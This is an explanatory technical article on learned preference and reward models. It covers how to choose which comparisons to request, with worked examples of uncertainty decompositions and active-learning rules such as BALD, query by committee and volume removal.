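# Noise and ignorance in learned preference models: choosing which comparisons to request

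## What is a preference model, and why choose its comparisons?

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two things a person will call better. It learns from comparisons in which a person sees two items (two answers to the same question, two X-ray images, two movements of a robot arm) and chooses which is better, or sweeter, or more severely diseased. That choice is the label. The model derives scores from the labels and uses them to predict the outcome of comparisons that nobody has made. A model that scores each item on its own and then compares the two scores is called a reward model.

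Bergström, Dubhashi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Active preference learning for ordering items in- and out-of-sample* that marks on an arbitrary scale, such as one out of ten, tend to be inconsistent. The statistician Ralph Bradley came to the method of comparing items in pairs through food tasting, where there is no natural measuring scale and tasters tire if they face many samples at once (*Paired Comparisons*, 1982).

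### From choices to scores

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone described how to measure quality from inconsistent choices. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* considers an observer who sees the same pair of handwriting specimens twice and may choose differently each time. Thurstone supposed that each look at a specimen produces an impression of quality that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. The closer two specimens are in quality, the more often these fluctuations reverse their order, so the distance between them can be estimated from how often each one wins. In Thurstone's simplest case, where all impressions fluctuate independently and by the same amount, a specimen that wins 84% of the time is about 1.4 standard deviations better than the other.

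Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry published the version that most preference models now use in 1952. They had rediscovered it: Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who had worked it out for chess in the 1920s. The Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive number, its worth, and assumes that item A beats item B with probability equal to A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. Taking logarithms turns the worths into scores that can be subtracted. If Δ is the reward gap, the first item's score minus the second's, then the first item wins with probability

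p = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Negative gaps mirror these, so −1 gives 27%.

Each extra unit of gap in score multiplies the odds by about 2.7. So if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time, and nobody has to compare A and C to find that out. Four items form six pairs, but the model describes all six with three free numbers because one of the four scores can be set arbitrarily. Adding ten to every score changes no gap and therefore no prediction, so comparisons can show how far apart items are but not how good they are in absolute terms.

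Thurstone's curve comes from the normal distribution and differs slightly from the logistic one, but the difference hardly matters in practice. Bradley cites a test on typewriter carbon papers in which the two gave very similar results. He preferred the logistic version because more extensions of it existed.

Three other assumptions matter more: all items lie on a single scale, the randomness of an answer depends only on the gap, and all judges are interchangeable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe a common fix for the last one, which is to multiply the gap by a reliability number β for each judge. When the gap is 1, a judge with β = 2 picks the higher-scored item 88% of the time, and a judge with β = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. These percentages are ambiguous, though, because a careful judge comparing items with a small gap can produce the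 same ones as a careless judge comparing items with a large gap.

### Fitting the model

Fitting the model means finding the scores that best account for the labels, usually by maximum likelihood. For any set of scores, the model assigns a probability to each label that people gave. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole dataset, and the fitted scores are those that make it largest.

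Bradley works through a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 choices in all. The calculation starts with a worth of 0.25 for each version and adjusts the four worths round by round until each version's expected number of wins matches its actual number. The final worths for versions 1 to 4 are 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. With these worths, the model predicts that version 2 beats version 1 in 83% of comparisons, close to the 80% observed (112 of 140). It also predicts that version 3 would beat version 4 in 62% of comparisons, although no taster compared those two.

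A radiologist who has ranked one set of X-rays will want to place next week's images among them, but Bergström and colleagues note that a separate score for each item cannot do this. A model can do it by computing the score from the item's content. For text, according to Liu and colleagues, engineers usually take a language model already trained on large amounts of writing and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to minimize the average of −log σ(Δ), where Δ is now the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one. This is again maximum likelihood. Confident mistakes have the most influence on the correction, because a label adds 2.13 to the sum before averaging if the model gave the chosen answer a probability of only 12%, but 0.13 if it gave that answer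 88%.

### What the models are for, and why labels run short

The best-known use of preference models is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training language models. Liu and colleagues describe three stages. The language model first learns to imitate answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of its answers, and a reward model learns from their labels. Finally, the language model produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the language model towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started. The comparisons cover qualities such as tone, politeness and safety, which have no single correct answer to imitate, and people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write the ideal one. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train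 the language model directly on the comparisons, but they keep the Bradley–Terry assumption.

In robotics, the items are trajectories, which are short stretches of movement. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use a network that scores each moment of a trajectory and adds up the scores, so one answer about a whole movement informs the score of every moment in it. A robot can then learn a task without anyone having written a formula for success. In medical imaging, the goal is often the ordering itself, such as a ranking of X-rays by how far a disease has progressed.

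In all three fields, labeling takes time and money, and labeling X-rays takes trained radiologists' time. The number of possible comparisons grows with the square of the number of items, so 100 images form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500.

Each answer also carries little information. The standard measure is entropy, which expresses in bits how unpredictable an answer is before it arrives. For a question with two possible answers of probability p and 1 − p it is

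H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. A comparison also has two possible answers, so it can never provide more than 1 bit. This is why Zhou and Biyik consider it often impractical to ask a person thousands of questions for each new reward model. In the X-ray example, identifying the correct order of 100 images takes about 525 bits. If the answers are the only information available, that means at least 525 answers, even if the radiologist never errs.

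Many comparisons yield far less than the maximum of one bit. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, whose result reveals little about either player's strength. Picking pairs at random uses part of the budget on comparisons like this. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) also starts from the observation that some pairs of responses matter more than others, and treats choosing pairs as a problem in its own right.

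### Choosing comparisons as the labels come in

Active learning uses the current model to choose which labels to request next. A single best-fitting set of scores doesn't show what the model has yet to learn, so active learning relies on the posterior, which weights the possible parameter values by how plausible they are given the labels seen so far. Suppose a pair has only two possible reward gaps, +1 and −1, which are equally plausible at the start. A label favouring the first item has probability 73% if the gap is +1 and 27% if it is −1, so after one such label the weights are 73% and 27%. A second label favouring the first item would move them to 88% and 12%, while one favouring the second item would return them to 50% each.

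A neural network has too many parameters for researchers to compute the posterior exactly, so they approximate it. Many train several networks separately and treat them as samples from the posterior. Zhou and Biyik instead compress the network's parameters into a much smaller set, keep a bell-shaped distribution over that set, and draw as many sample reward models from it as they need.

An acquisition function turns the model's current state into a score for each candidate comparison, and the learner requests the comparisons with the highest scores. Liu and colleagues list several common choices, including the entropy of the predicted answer, the variance of the reward gap across the posterior, and the information that the label would be expected to give about the parameters. Whatever the function, the loop is the same:

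1. Fit the model to the labels in hand, which may be a small starting set.
2. Assemble a pool of candidate comparisons without labels, and compute the acquisition function for each.
3. Request labels for the highest-scoring comparison, or for a batch.
4. Add the new labels to the data, refit, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Versions of the loop differ in how they request labels, refit the model and receive candidates. Bergström and colleagues request one label at a time, so every choice can use all the earlier answers. Shen and colleagues request batches, which suits a large project with many annotators, but several of their rules then have to score the batch as a whole, because ten near-copies of the best question are worth little more than one. An ensemble of networks normally trains again on all the data after each round, whereas Zhou and Biyik's method updates its posterior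 with only the latest answer. Truong's *Model-Based Preference Optimization* describes systems that see candidates one by one and must decide immediately whether to request a label.

The loop may not reduce the number of comparisons needed. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a system for collecting preference data for language models, produced significantly stronger models than fixed selection rules did, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) cautions that simple baselines can be surprisingly competitive when the language model is already strong. The benefit depends largely on whether the acquisition function picks comparisons the preference model can learn from, and the predicted probability can be a misleading guide to which ones those are.

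A small experiment from Bradley and Terry's 1952 work shows how disagreement between judges can produce a prediction near 50%. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The scores fitted to the first judge's answers give diet 3 a 90% probability of beating diet 1, while those fitted to the second judge's answers give 24%. Pooling the answers gives 57%. Five tastings per pair is little evidence, but Bradley's test attributed most of the variation in the data to disagreement between the judges and very little to preferences they shared. If the two tastes balanced exactly on a larger panel, the model would predict 50%, and a thousand more labels from that panel would not change the prediction.

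There is also a fourth diet, which nobody has tasted. Everyone might like it far better than diet 1, with a gap of +3, or far worse, with a gap of −3. If the model treats these as equally likely, it averages 95% and 5% and again predicts 50%. This time, a handful of labels would show which is true. Both predictions have an entropy of 1 bit, so a rule that uses only the predicted probability ranks the two comparisons equally. An ordinary reward model doesn't help tell them apart because, as *RewardUQ* (2026) points out, it outputs one number per answer and leaves out the uncertainty that comes from limited data.

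## What separates noise in a judgement from ignorance about it?

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili can only assign 50% to each answer in both cases. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word but not about the coin.

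In a preference model, noise (aleatoric uncertainty) is the doubt about a label that would remain even if someone knew the model's parameters exactly. Ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is the doubt that comes from not knowing the parameters, and more labels can reduce it. The pork panel with exactly balanced tastes is a case of noise, like the coin, and the diet that nobody has tasted is a case of ignorance, like the Swahili word.

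The averaged prediction is 50% for both pairs of diets, so to separate noise from ignorance, a learner has to keep the individual predictions of the plausible parameter settings as well as their average.

### Dividing the total into two parts

Write p for the probability that one plausible setting of the parameters gives to the first item winning, E for an average over the posterior, and p̄ for the average of p. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, H(p̄). Now imagine that someone revealed the true parameters. The remaining doubt would be H(p) for whichever p turned out to be right. Nobody knows which one that is, so the usual measure of noise is the average, E[H(p)]. Ignorance is the amount that the revelation would remove on average:

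H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + I.

The last term, I, is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. It can't be negative, because the entropy curve is shaped like an arch. A straight line between two points on the curve lies below it, so the average of several entropies never exceeds the entropy of the average.

Mutual information is symmetric, so learning the label would reveal as much about the parameters as learning the parameters would reveal about the label. I is therefore also the information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters from one label. The selection rule BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement) requests the comparison with the largest I.

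Suppose the posterior contains only two parameter settings, each with a weight of one half, and there are three comparisons, A, B and C. For A, both settings predict that the first item wins 50% of the time. For B, one setting predicts 90% and the other 10%. For C, the predictions are 99% and 60%.

| Comparison | Plausible values of p | Total, bits | Noise, bits | Ignorance, bits | Total, variance | Noise, variance | Ignorance, variance |
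|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.160 |
| C | 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.732 | 0.526 | 0.206 | 0.163 | 0.125 | 0.038 |

A and B have the same average and the same total, but A's total is all noise, while slightly more than half of B's is ignorance. B also illustrates the symmetry of mutual information. Before the label arrives, the two settings are equally likely, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the parameters. Whichever item wins, the weights move to 90% and 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits. The label therefore removes 0.53 bits, which equals the ignorance in the table.

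The value of a label for C depends on which item wins. A win for the first item has an average probability of 79.5% and moves the weights only to 62% and 38%. A win for the second item is rarer but raises the weight of the 60% setting to 98%, because an upset is 40 times as likely under that setting as under the other. Averaged over both outcomes, the gain is 0.21 bits, compared with zero for A, even though A has the larger total.

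The right-hand columns of the table use variance. Record the label as 1 if the first item wins and 0 if it loses. A label with probability p then has variance p(1 − p), and the averaged prediction has variance p̄(1 − p̄), or p̄ − p̄². The average variance within the settings is E[p(1 − p)], or p̄ − E[p²]. Subtracting the second quantity from the first leaves E[p²] − p̄², which is the definition of the variance of p. So

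p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p),

where the terms are again total, noise and ignorance. *RewardUQ* applies both splits to preference labels and credits their derivation to Depeweg and colleagues, who set them out in 2018.

The two splits can rank comparisons differently. If the plausible predictions for a fourth comparison are 70% and 30%, the ignorance about it is 0.040 in variance, slightly more than C's, but 0.12 in bits, little more than half of C's. Entropy gives more weight to disagreement between predictions near 0 or 1, where one unexpected result is strong evidence.

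*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that the choice between variance and entropy need not be arbitrary. It starts from a decision and a loss function, which sets the penalty for getting the decision wrong. Uncertainty is then the lowest expected loss that any decision can achieve under the learner's beliefs. If the task is to state a number and the penalty is the squared error, this expected loss is the variance. If the task is to state a probability and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, it is the entropy. Reward models usually train on the logarithmic penalty, so entropy is the natural measure for predicting labels, but other uses of the model may need another measure.

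### Why the same comparison gets different answers

Noise in a preference model comes mostly from people and has several causes, including the inconsistency Thurstone described in a single observer.

Another cause is that people want different things. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, point out that each person can still answer a subjective question predictably. If one person always prefers the shorter of two answers and a colleague always prefers the longer, each is consistent, but their pooled labels look random. Gruber and colleagues distinguish subjectivity from ambiguity, which they link to variation within a person's answers as well as across the group.

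Missing context has a similar effect. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller is safe to take. One answer gives the adult dose, and the other asks who the patient is. A labeler who pictures an adult may choose the first answer, and one who pictures a parent with a sick child may choose the second. They might agree if the question mentioned the patient's age.

Finally, people sometimes misread an answer or press the wrong button. If these mistakes reverse 5% of labels, an item that would otherwise win 99% of the time wins only 94% of the time, and the entropy of the label rises from 0.08 to 0.32 bits. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate term for such mistakes, so it accounts for the extra losses by shrinking the reward gap.

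Researchers disagree about how much of this variation to treat as error. Gruber and colleagues describe a long tradition of correcting or removing disagreement, and a newer one that treats plausible differences as information. They use "noise" for errors alone and count plausible variation as part of the signal. They also see the usual way of distinguishing the two as circular, because people take disagreement as evidence that a question is subjective, then use the belief that it is subjective as a reason not to count the disagreement as error.

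The definition in terms of parameters avoids that judgement. All four causes produce noise for a model whose only inputs are the two items, because knowing the model's parameters would not reveal who is answering, what they have assumed or whether their finger will slip. The causes still need different remedies. Repeated answers from one person average out slips and inconsistency, a record of who gave each answer helps with differences in taste, and a fuller question helps with missing context. Several of these remedies change the model or its inputs, which also moves the boundary between noise and ignorance.

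### Noise for one model, ignorance for another

Suppose half of a large crowd prefers the first of two answers 90% of the time, and the other half prefers it 10% of the time. A model that sees only the answers will learn to predict 50%. With enough labels, every plausible setting of its parameters gives that prediction, so the comparison looks like A, with 1 bit of noise and no ignorance.

If the model now has each labeler's name and a parameter for each labeler's taste, the plausible predictions for a new labeler are 90% and 10%. The comparison then looks like B, with 0.47 bits of noise and 0.53 bits of ignorance. One answer from the new labeler moves the weights on these predictions to 90% and 10%, and a second matching answer on a similar question moves them to about 99% and 1%. Adding the names and taste parameters doesn't change the people or the total uncertainty, but it turns more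 than half of the noise into ignorance that a few labels can remove.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the general argument with a classification problem. When a model is given only one feature of each point, two groups overlap, and it can't classify the points in the middle with certainty. Adding a second feature separates the groups and removes the noise. But a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data, so adding inputs tends to reduce noise and increase ignorance. In the crowd example, the model now has to learn about each labeler separately, and someone who gives only one or two answers may leave before it has learned enough to use those answers.

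Writing for engineers who analyse risk and reliability, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. By this test, disagreement in an anonymous crowd is noise if the company cannot identify its labelers, but ignorance if it has their names and has not used them. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the distinction useful because it shows where further work could reduce uncertainty. Engineers have kept using it, and Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, regard accurate modelling of both types as critical.

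Preference models can also differ in where they place the noise. *RewardUQ* describes the usual assumption, in which every answer has one fixed score and all the randomness enters when a person chooses between two answers. Some researchers instead let each score fluctuate too, following a bell-shaped distribution. This flattens the logistic curve. Under the usual assumption, a gap of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance of being chosen. If each score also fluctuates with a standard deviation of 1, the chance falls to about 82%. With very large fluctuations, it approaches 50% whatever the gap. An unpredictable label may therefore indicate a small gap under one model and a large gap between fluctuating scores under another.

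When a model has the wrong form, its error can show up as noise. For example, a group might prefer item A to item B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. No single scale can represent this cycle, so the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. As labels accumulate, the posterior concentrates on that fit. The model's uncertainty about each answer then splits into 1 bit of noise and no ignorance, although the entropy of the group's actual answers is only 0.47 bits.

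Hüllermeier and Waegeman call doubt about the form of the model "model uncertainty", and doubt about the best parameters within a given form "approximation uncertainty". Both are kinds of ignorance, but the two splits measure only approximation uncertainty. Measuring model uncertainty would require comparing all the forms the model might have taken, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman consider infeasible in practice. The splits also don't detect a mistake shared by everyone who answers, because the labels agree with one another.

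### Are entropy and mutual information the right measures?

Even if the form of the model is right, the numbers in the entropy split may not measure noise and ignorance. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) accept the mathematics but dispute its interpretation. Their central example is a learner that has seen no data, so that every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The split gives 0.72 bits of noise and only 0.28 bits of ignorance, although one would expect the learner's uncertainty to be almost all ignorance.

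Mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the weight is on p = 0 and half on p = 1. A learner with these beliefs already knows a good deal, because it is sure the outcome is fixed and only lacks which outcome it is. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. They add that it changes when beliefs shift without becoming wider or narrower. For example, mutual information is higher for a learner that considers every value of p from 0.45 to 0.85 equally plausible than for one whose range is 0.3 to 0.7, although both ranges have a width of 0.4.

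How much this matters depends on what mutual information is used for. If p must be 0 or 1, one label reveals which, so it provides one bit. If p could be anything, one label leaves most of the possibilities open and provides 0.28 bits. Mutual information ranks these two cases correctly by how much the next label will teach. It is a poor measure of how much the learner doesn't know in total, because complete ignorance about p may take many labels to remove. Wimmer and colleagues note that the active-learning work behind BALD had a slightly different purpose from theirs, which was to reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

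The noise estimate also has a weakness, which comparison C shows. Its estimated noise is 0.53 bits, the average of 0.08 for the 99% setting and 0.97 for the 60% setting. If the posterior contains the truth, one of those two figures is right, so 0.53 must be wrong. Wimmer and colleagues object to treating noise and ignorance as separate quantities that simply add up, because the estimate of noise depends on how much the learner already knows.

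They tested this with handwritten digits and small colour photographs, using either ensembles of ten networks or a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the parameters of one trained network. They expected the estimated ignorance to fall and the estimated noise to rise toward its true level as the training data grew from 1% to 100% of the available images. In three of the four combinations of images and method, the estimated noise started high and fell too. More training images can't make the test images less ambiguous, so part of the early "noise" must have been ignorance.

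In another test, networks trained to tell tall rectangles from wide ones were given irregular polygons. The ensemble's estimates of noise and ignorance both rose, while with the Laplace approximation almost all the increase was in ignorance. The split between noise and ignorance for the same image can therefore depend on how the posterior is approximated.

One response is to use variance. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes measures that treat each possible label separately, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) adopts the variance version on the ground that it avoids the failings of mutual information. It does avoid the problem with shifts, because moving a range of beliefs does not change its variance, but the problem with complete ignorance remains. When every value of p is equally plausible,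 the variance split assigns two thirds of the total to noise and only one third to ignorance, and measured ignorance is again highest for a learner that divides its belief evenly between p = 0 and p = 1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already noted this defect of variance.

A more radical alternative, from *How to measure uncertainty in uncertainty sampling for active learning* (Nguyen, Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021), measures how well the data support each outcome. It divides each parameter setting's likelihood by that of the best setting, so the best scores 1. The support that a setting gives to an item is the smaller of two numbers: this relative likelihood, and the margin by which the setting favours the item (0.8 if it predicts a 90% chance that the item is preferred). The item's overall support is the highest that any setting gives it. Ignorance is the smaller of the two items' overall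 supports, and noise is 1 minus the larger.

Before any data arrive, all settings fit equally well, including those that make either item a certain winner. Both items therefore have a support of 1, so ignorance is 1 and noise is 0, as Wimmer and colleagues would want. Comparison A has an ignorance of 0 and a noise of 1, and B has an ignorance of 0.8 and a noise of 0.2. C has an ignorance of 0 because both settings favour the first item. The measure covers only which item people prefer, so a reward model that must also learn how strongly they prefer it would miss what it could learn from C.

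Bickford Smith and colleagues go further and recommend replacing the two-part view, arguing that researchers use two words for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the average entropy E[H(p)], and the uncertainty a model would retain after unlimited data, all of which can differ. "Epistemic" has meant both uncertainty about the parameters and the amount by which a prediction's uncertainty would eventually fall. These can differ too, because very different parameter settings may give the same prediction.

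In their replacement, irreducible uncertainty is what would remain on average after unlimited further data. Making this precise requires specifying the loss function, the method that turns data into predictions, and the policy that decides which data to collect. The policy matters for preference models. If no taster is ever served diet 4, the model will never learn how it compares with diet 1. That uncertainty is irreducible under the policy, although a single round of tasting would reduce it. With a correctly specified model and exact updating, the dependence on the policy can disappear if the policy samples densely from all possible inputs. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn that any error in the model's form or in its updating restores this dependence.

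On this view, mutual information only estimates how far the uncertainty about a label will eventually fall, and the estimate can be rough. In comparison C, if the true probability is 99%, unlimited data will reduce the entropy from 0.73 to 0.08 bits, a fall of 0.65. If it is 60%, the entropy will rise by 0.24 to 0.97 bits, so good data can leave a model less certain about an answer than it was before. The ignorance of 0.21 bits is the average of this fall and rise, and is not close to either.

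Bickford Smith and colleagues measured the errors in simple problems, chosen so that they could compute the posterior exactly and be sure that the model would eventually converge to the truth. With few observations, mutual information was often far from the actual long-run fall in entropy. It was closer to the average information that the next observation would actually provide about the parameters.

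This may explain why, in some active-learning experiments, selecting data by mutual information produced better models even though the plain entropy of the prediction was a better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. A learner that chooses one label at a time needs an estimate of how much information the next label will provide, and mutual information is such an estimate. Bickford Smith and colleagues don't claim that this holds in every setting, and they report that targeting the predictions one cares about can be even more effective than targeting the parameters.

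Other researchers defend the distinction by showing that the two estimates behave differently in practice. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) studies networks that identify human-readable concepts in an input and then use them to make a prediction. Its estimate of ignorance was higher when predictions were wrong, while its estimate of noise was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions and instead followed the ambiguity of the input. The experiment supports estimating noise and ignorance separately, but it does not justify the entropy split. It estimated ignorance from disagreement within an ensemble and noise from a separately learned measure of ambiguity, so it did not calculate either by subtracting the other from a total.

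*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, acknowledges that its estimates of noise and ignorance both rise when images are corrupted. It concludes that theory alone cannot validate a separation of the two, so it checks the noise estimate against disagreement between human annotators and the ignorance estimate against a change in the kind of image.

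The papers that criticize the entropy split weaken the case for using it to choose comparisons less than their titles suggest. Its ignorance term is a defensible estimate of how much the learner will gain from one label, provided that the posterior is sound. Its noise term is less trustworthy, particularly early on, when a learner that avoids comparisons it rates as noisy might be avoiding some that it just hasn't learned about yet.

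### When "aleatoric" means the total

Some papers call the entropy of a single model's prediction "aleatoric". *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that a learner giving only one probability treats it as exact, so its ignorance is zero by definition and all of its entropy counts as noise. This definition is consistent, but the ignorance is zero only because the learner doesn't represent it.

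Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) follow this usage in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, which covers models that judge whether each step of a mathematical solution is correct. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of one model's prediction and epistemic uncertainty as the variance across an ensemble. To select solutions for labeling, however, they compute the "aleatoric" part from the ensemble's average prediction, so it measures total uncertainty. They flag a step when that average is too close to 50%. Comparisons A and B both average exactly 50%, so this test would treat them alike, even though more than half of B's uncertainty is ignorance.

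Duan and colleagues found that selecting solutions by both criteria worked better than using either alone, and concluded that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are complementary. In terms of the two splits, though, their "aleatoric" criterion measured total uncertainty and their epistemic one measured ignorance, so the experiment doesn't show that labels are more useful where the answers are noisier. A step in a proof is normally either right or wrong, so much of the doubt about it may be ignorance.

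The same problem arises with methods that *RewardUQ* lists under the reward margin. These methods treat a small gap between two scores as uncertainty about the preference, but they don't model uncertainty about the scores. For example, a reward model whose final layer starts with all its parameters at zero gives every answer the same score, so it predicts 50% for every comparison. Its "aleatoric" uncertainty is 1 bit for each pair before anyone has supplied a label, and it falls for many pairs as soon as training begins.

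## Why not ask about the comparisons the model is least sure of?

Uncertainty sampling requests the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to one half. It takes little compute because it needs only one fitted model and no posterior, and Nguyen and colleagues count it among the most popular approaches to active learning. Some versions choose by highest entropy, lowest confidence in the likelier answer, or smallest margin between the answers, but with only two possible answers these all rank the comparisons the same way.

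The argument for uncertainty sampling is that the expected information from a label cannot exceed the label's entropy. For a comparison that the model predicts with 99% confidence, the limit is 0.08 bits. The unlikely answer would provide far more, but its predicted probability is only 1%. If people never made mistakes, a prediction of 50% would be ideal. Suppose a radiologist has ranked 127 X-rays by severity and wants to place a new one among them, with all 128 possible positions equally likely. Comparing the new image with the middle one rules out half the positions, comparing it with the middle of the remaining half rules out half again, and after seven comparisons only one position is left. The predicted probability is 50% for each comparison, so uncertainty sampling would pick exactly these seven, and each would provide a full bit.

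Real radiologists make mistakes, and they are most likely to do so near the end of this search, when they compare the new image with images of almost the same severity. The model still predicts 50%, but part of the uncertainty is now noise in the radiologist's answers. In comparison A from the previous section, all of the uncertainty is noise, because both plausible parameter settings predict 50%. Uncertainty sampling gives A a score of 1 bit, the same as B (90% and 10%) and higher than C (99% and 60%), which scores 0.73 bits. But a label for A gives the learner no information and leaves the prediction at 50%, so a learner that is free to repeat questions will request A again.

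Nguyen and colleagues show this happening with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that combines the evidence from each feature separately. Their example has four possible inputs, and the most uncertain one has true odds of 60 to 40. In simulation, uncertainty sampling eventually kept requesting labels for that one input. The repeated labels also distorted the classifier's estimate of how common each class is, which reversed its prediction for a different input. Naive Bayes is especially vulnerable to this distortion, but any learner wastes labels if it keeps requesting them for a question whose answer is random.

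### Rules that look for disagreement

An older alternative is query by committee, which H. Sebastian Seung and colleagues introduced in 1992. The learner trains several models on the same labels and requests the comparison on which they disagree most. Paul Christiano and colleagues used a version of this in 2017 to train reward models from human preferences. As Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) describe in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, each network in an ensemble votes for the item it scores higher. If a fraction f of the networks votes for the first item, the disagreement is f(1 − f), which is the variance of the votes.

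For B, the two settings vote for different items, so the disagreement is 0.25, the highest possible value. For C, both vote for the first item, so the disagreement is 0, although a label would provide 0.21 bits. The disagreement misses this information because a vote records only which item a model favours, not how strongly.

Counting votes does not reliably protect against noise. A also scores 0, but only because its predictions are exactly tied. If they were 51% and 49%, the votes would split and A would score 0.25, the same as B, even though its label would provide just 0.0003 bits of information.

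The learner can instead use the variance of the predicted probabilities, the previous section's measure of ignorance. It ranks B above C and gives only 0.0001 to the pair at 51% and 49%. Using the variance of the reward gap would put C almost level with B, because C's two gaps (4.6 and 0.4) are nearly as far apart as B's (2.2 and −2.2). But much of the distance between C's gaps is on the flat part of the logistic curve, where a large change in the gap hardly changes the answer people give, so a label gives little information about the gap.

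BALD, which Neil Houlsby and colleagues proposed in 2011 for classification and preference learning, chooses the comparison with the highest information gain, a measure that excludes uncertainty due to noise. To estimate information gain, the learner samples several reward models from the posterior, computes each one's prediction for a candidate comparison, and subtracts the expected noise from the total uncertainty, with both measured as entropy.

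| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling (entropy of the average, bits) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.732 |
| Query by committee (variance of the votes) | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Variance of the predicted probability | 0 | 0.160 | 0.038 |
| Variance of the reward gap | 0 | 4.83 | 4.39 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.206 |

### Volume removal

Robotics researchers found the weakness of uncertainty sampling in a rule that looks quite different. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car learn how people want it to drive by generating pairs of trajectories and asking which was better. They chose each pair by volume removal, which, as *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) explains, means removing as much as possible of the space of reward parameters still under consideration. Sadigh and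 colleagues bounded the number of questions needed, and their method converged faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not generate their own.

The reward in this line of work is usually a weighted sum of features, such as the car's speed and its distance from the centre of the lane, and the robot learns the weights. After each answer, it multiplies the plausibility of every setting of the weights by the probability of that answer under that setting. Normally it would then rescale the results to add up to 1. In volume removal, the volume removed is the amount by which their total falls below 1 before rescaling.

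Let p̄ again be the average predicted probability that the first item wins. If it does win, the total falls to p̄, so the answer removes 1 − p̄. If the second item wins, the answer removes p̄. The expected removal is

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄),

which is largest when p̄ is one half. For a question with two answers, volume removal therefore ranks comparisons in the same order as uncertainty sampling. It gives A and B 0.50 each and C 0.33.

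Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that a question can remove as much volume as possible and still teach the robot nothing. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, a person can only pick at random. Every setting of the weights therefore gives each answer a 50% probability, and either answer halves the plausibility of every setting. This removes half the volume, the most that a question with two answers can be expected to remove, but rescaling then restores exactly the beliefs the robot had before it asked.

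Their proof mistakenly averages the squares of each answer's probability, whereas the objective that the robot optimises squares the average. In the proof's version, B would score 0.18 and A 0.50. The theorem still holds, because numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal, which gives the same upper limit in both versions. But under the actual objective, the identical pair ties with every pair whose average prediction is 50%, including B. The 2019 paper calls the identical pair "the" global solution, while *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) correctly calls it "a" global solution.

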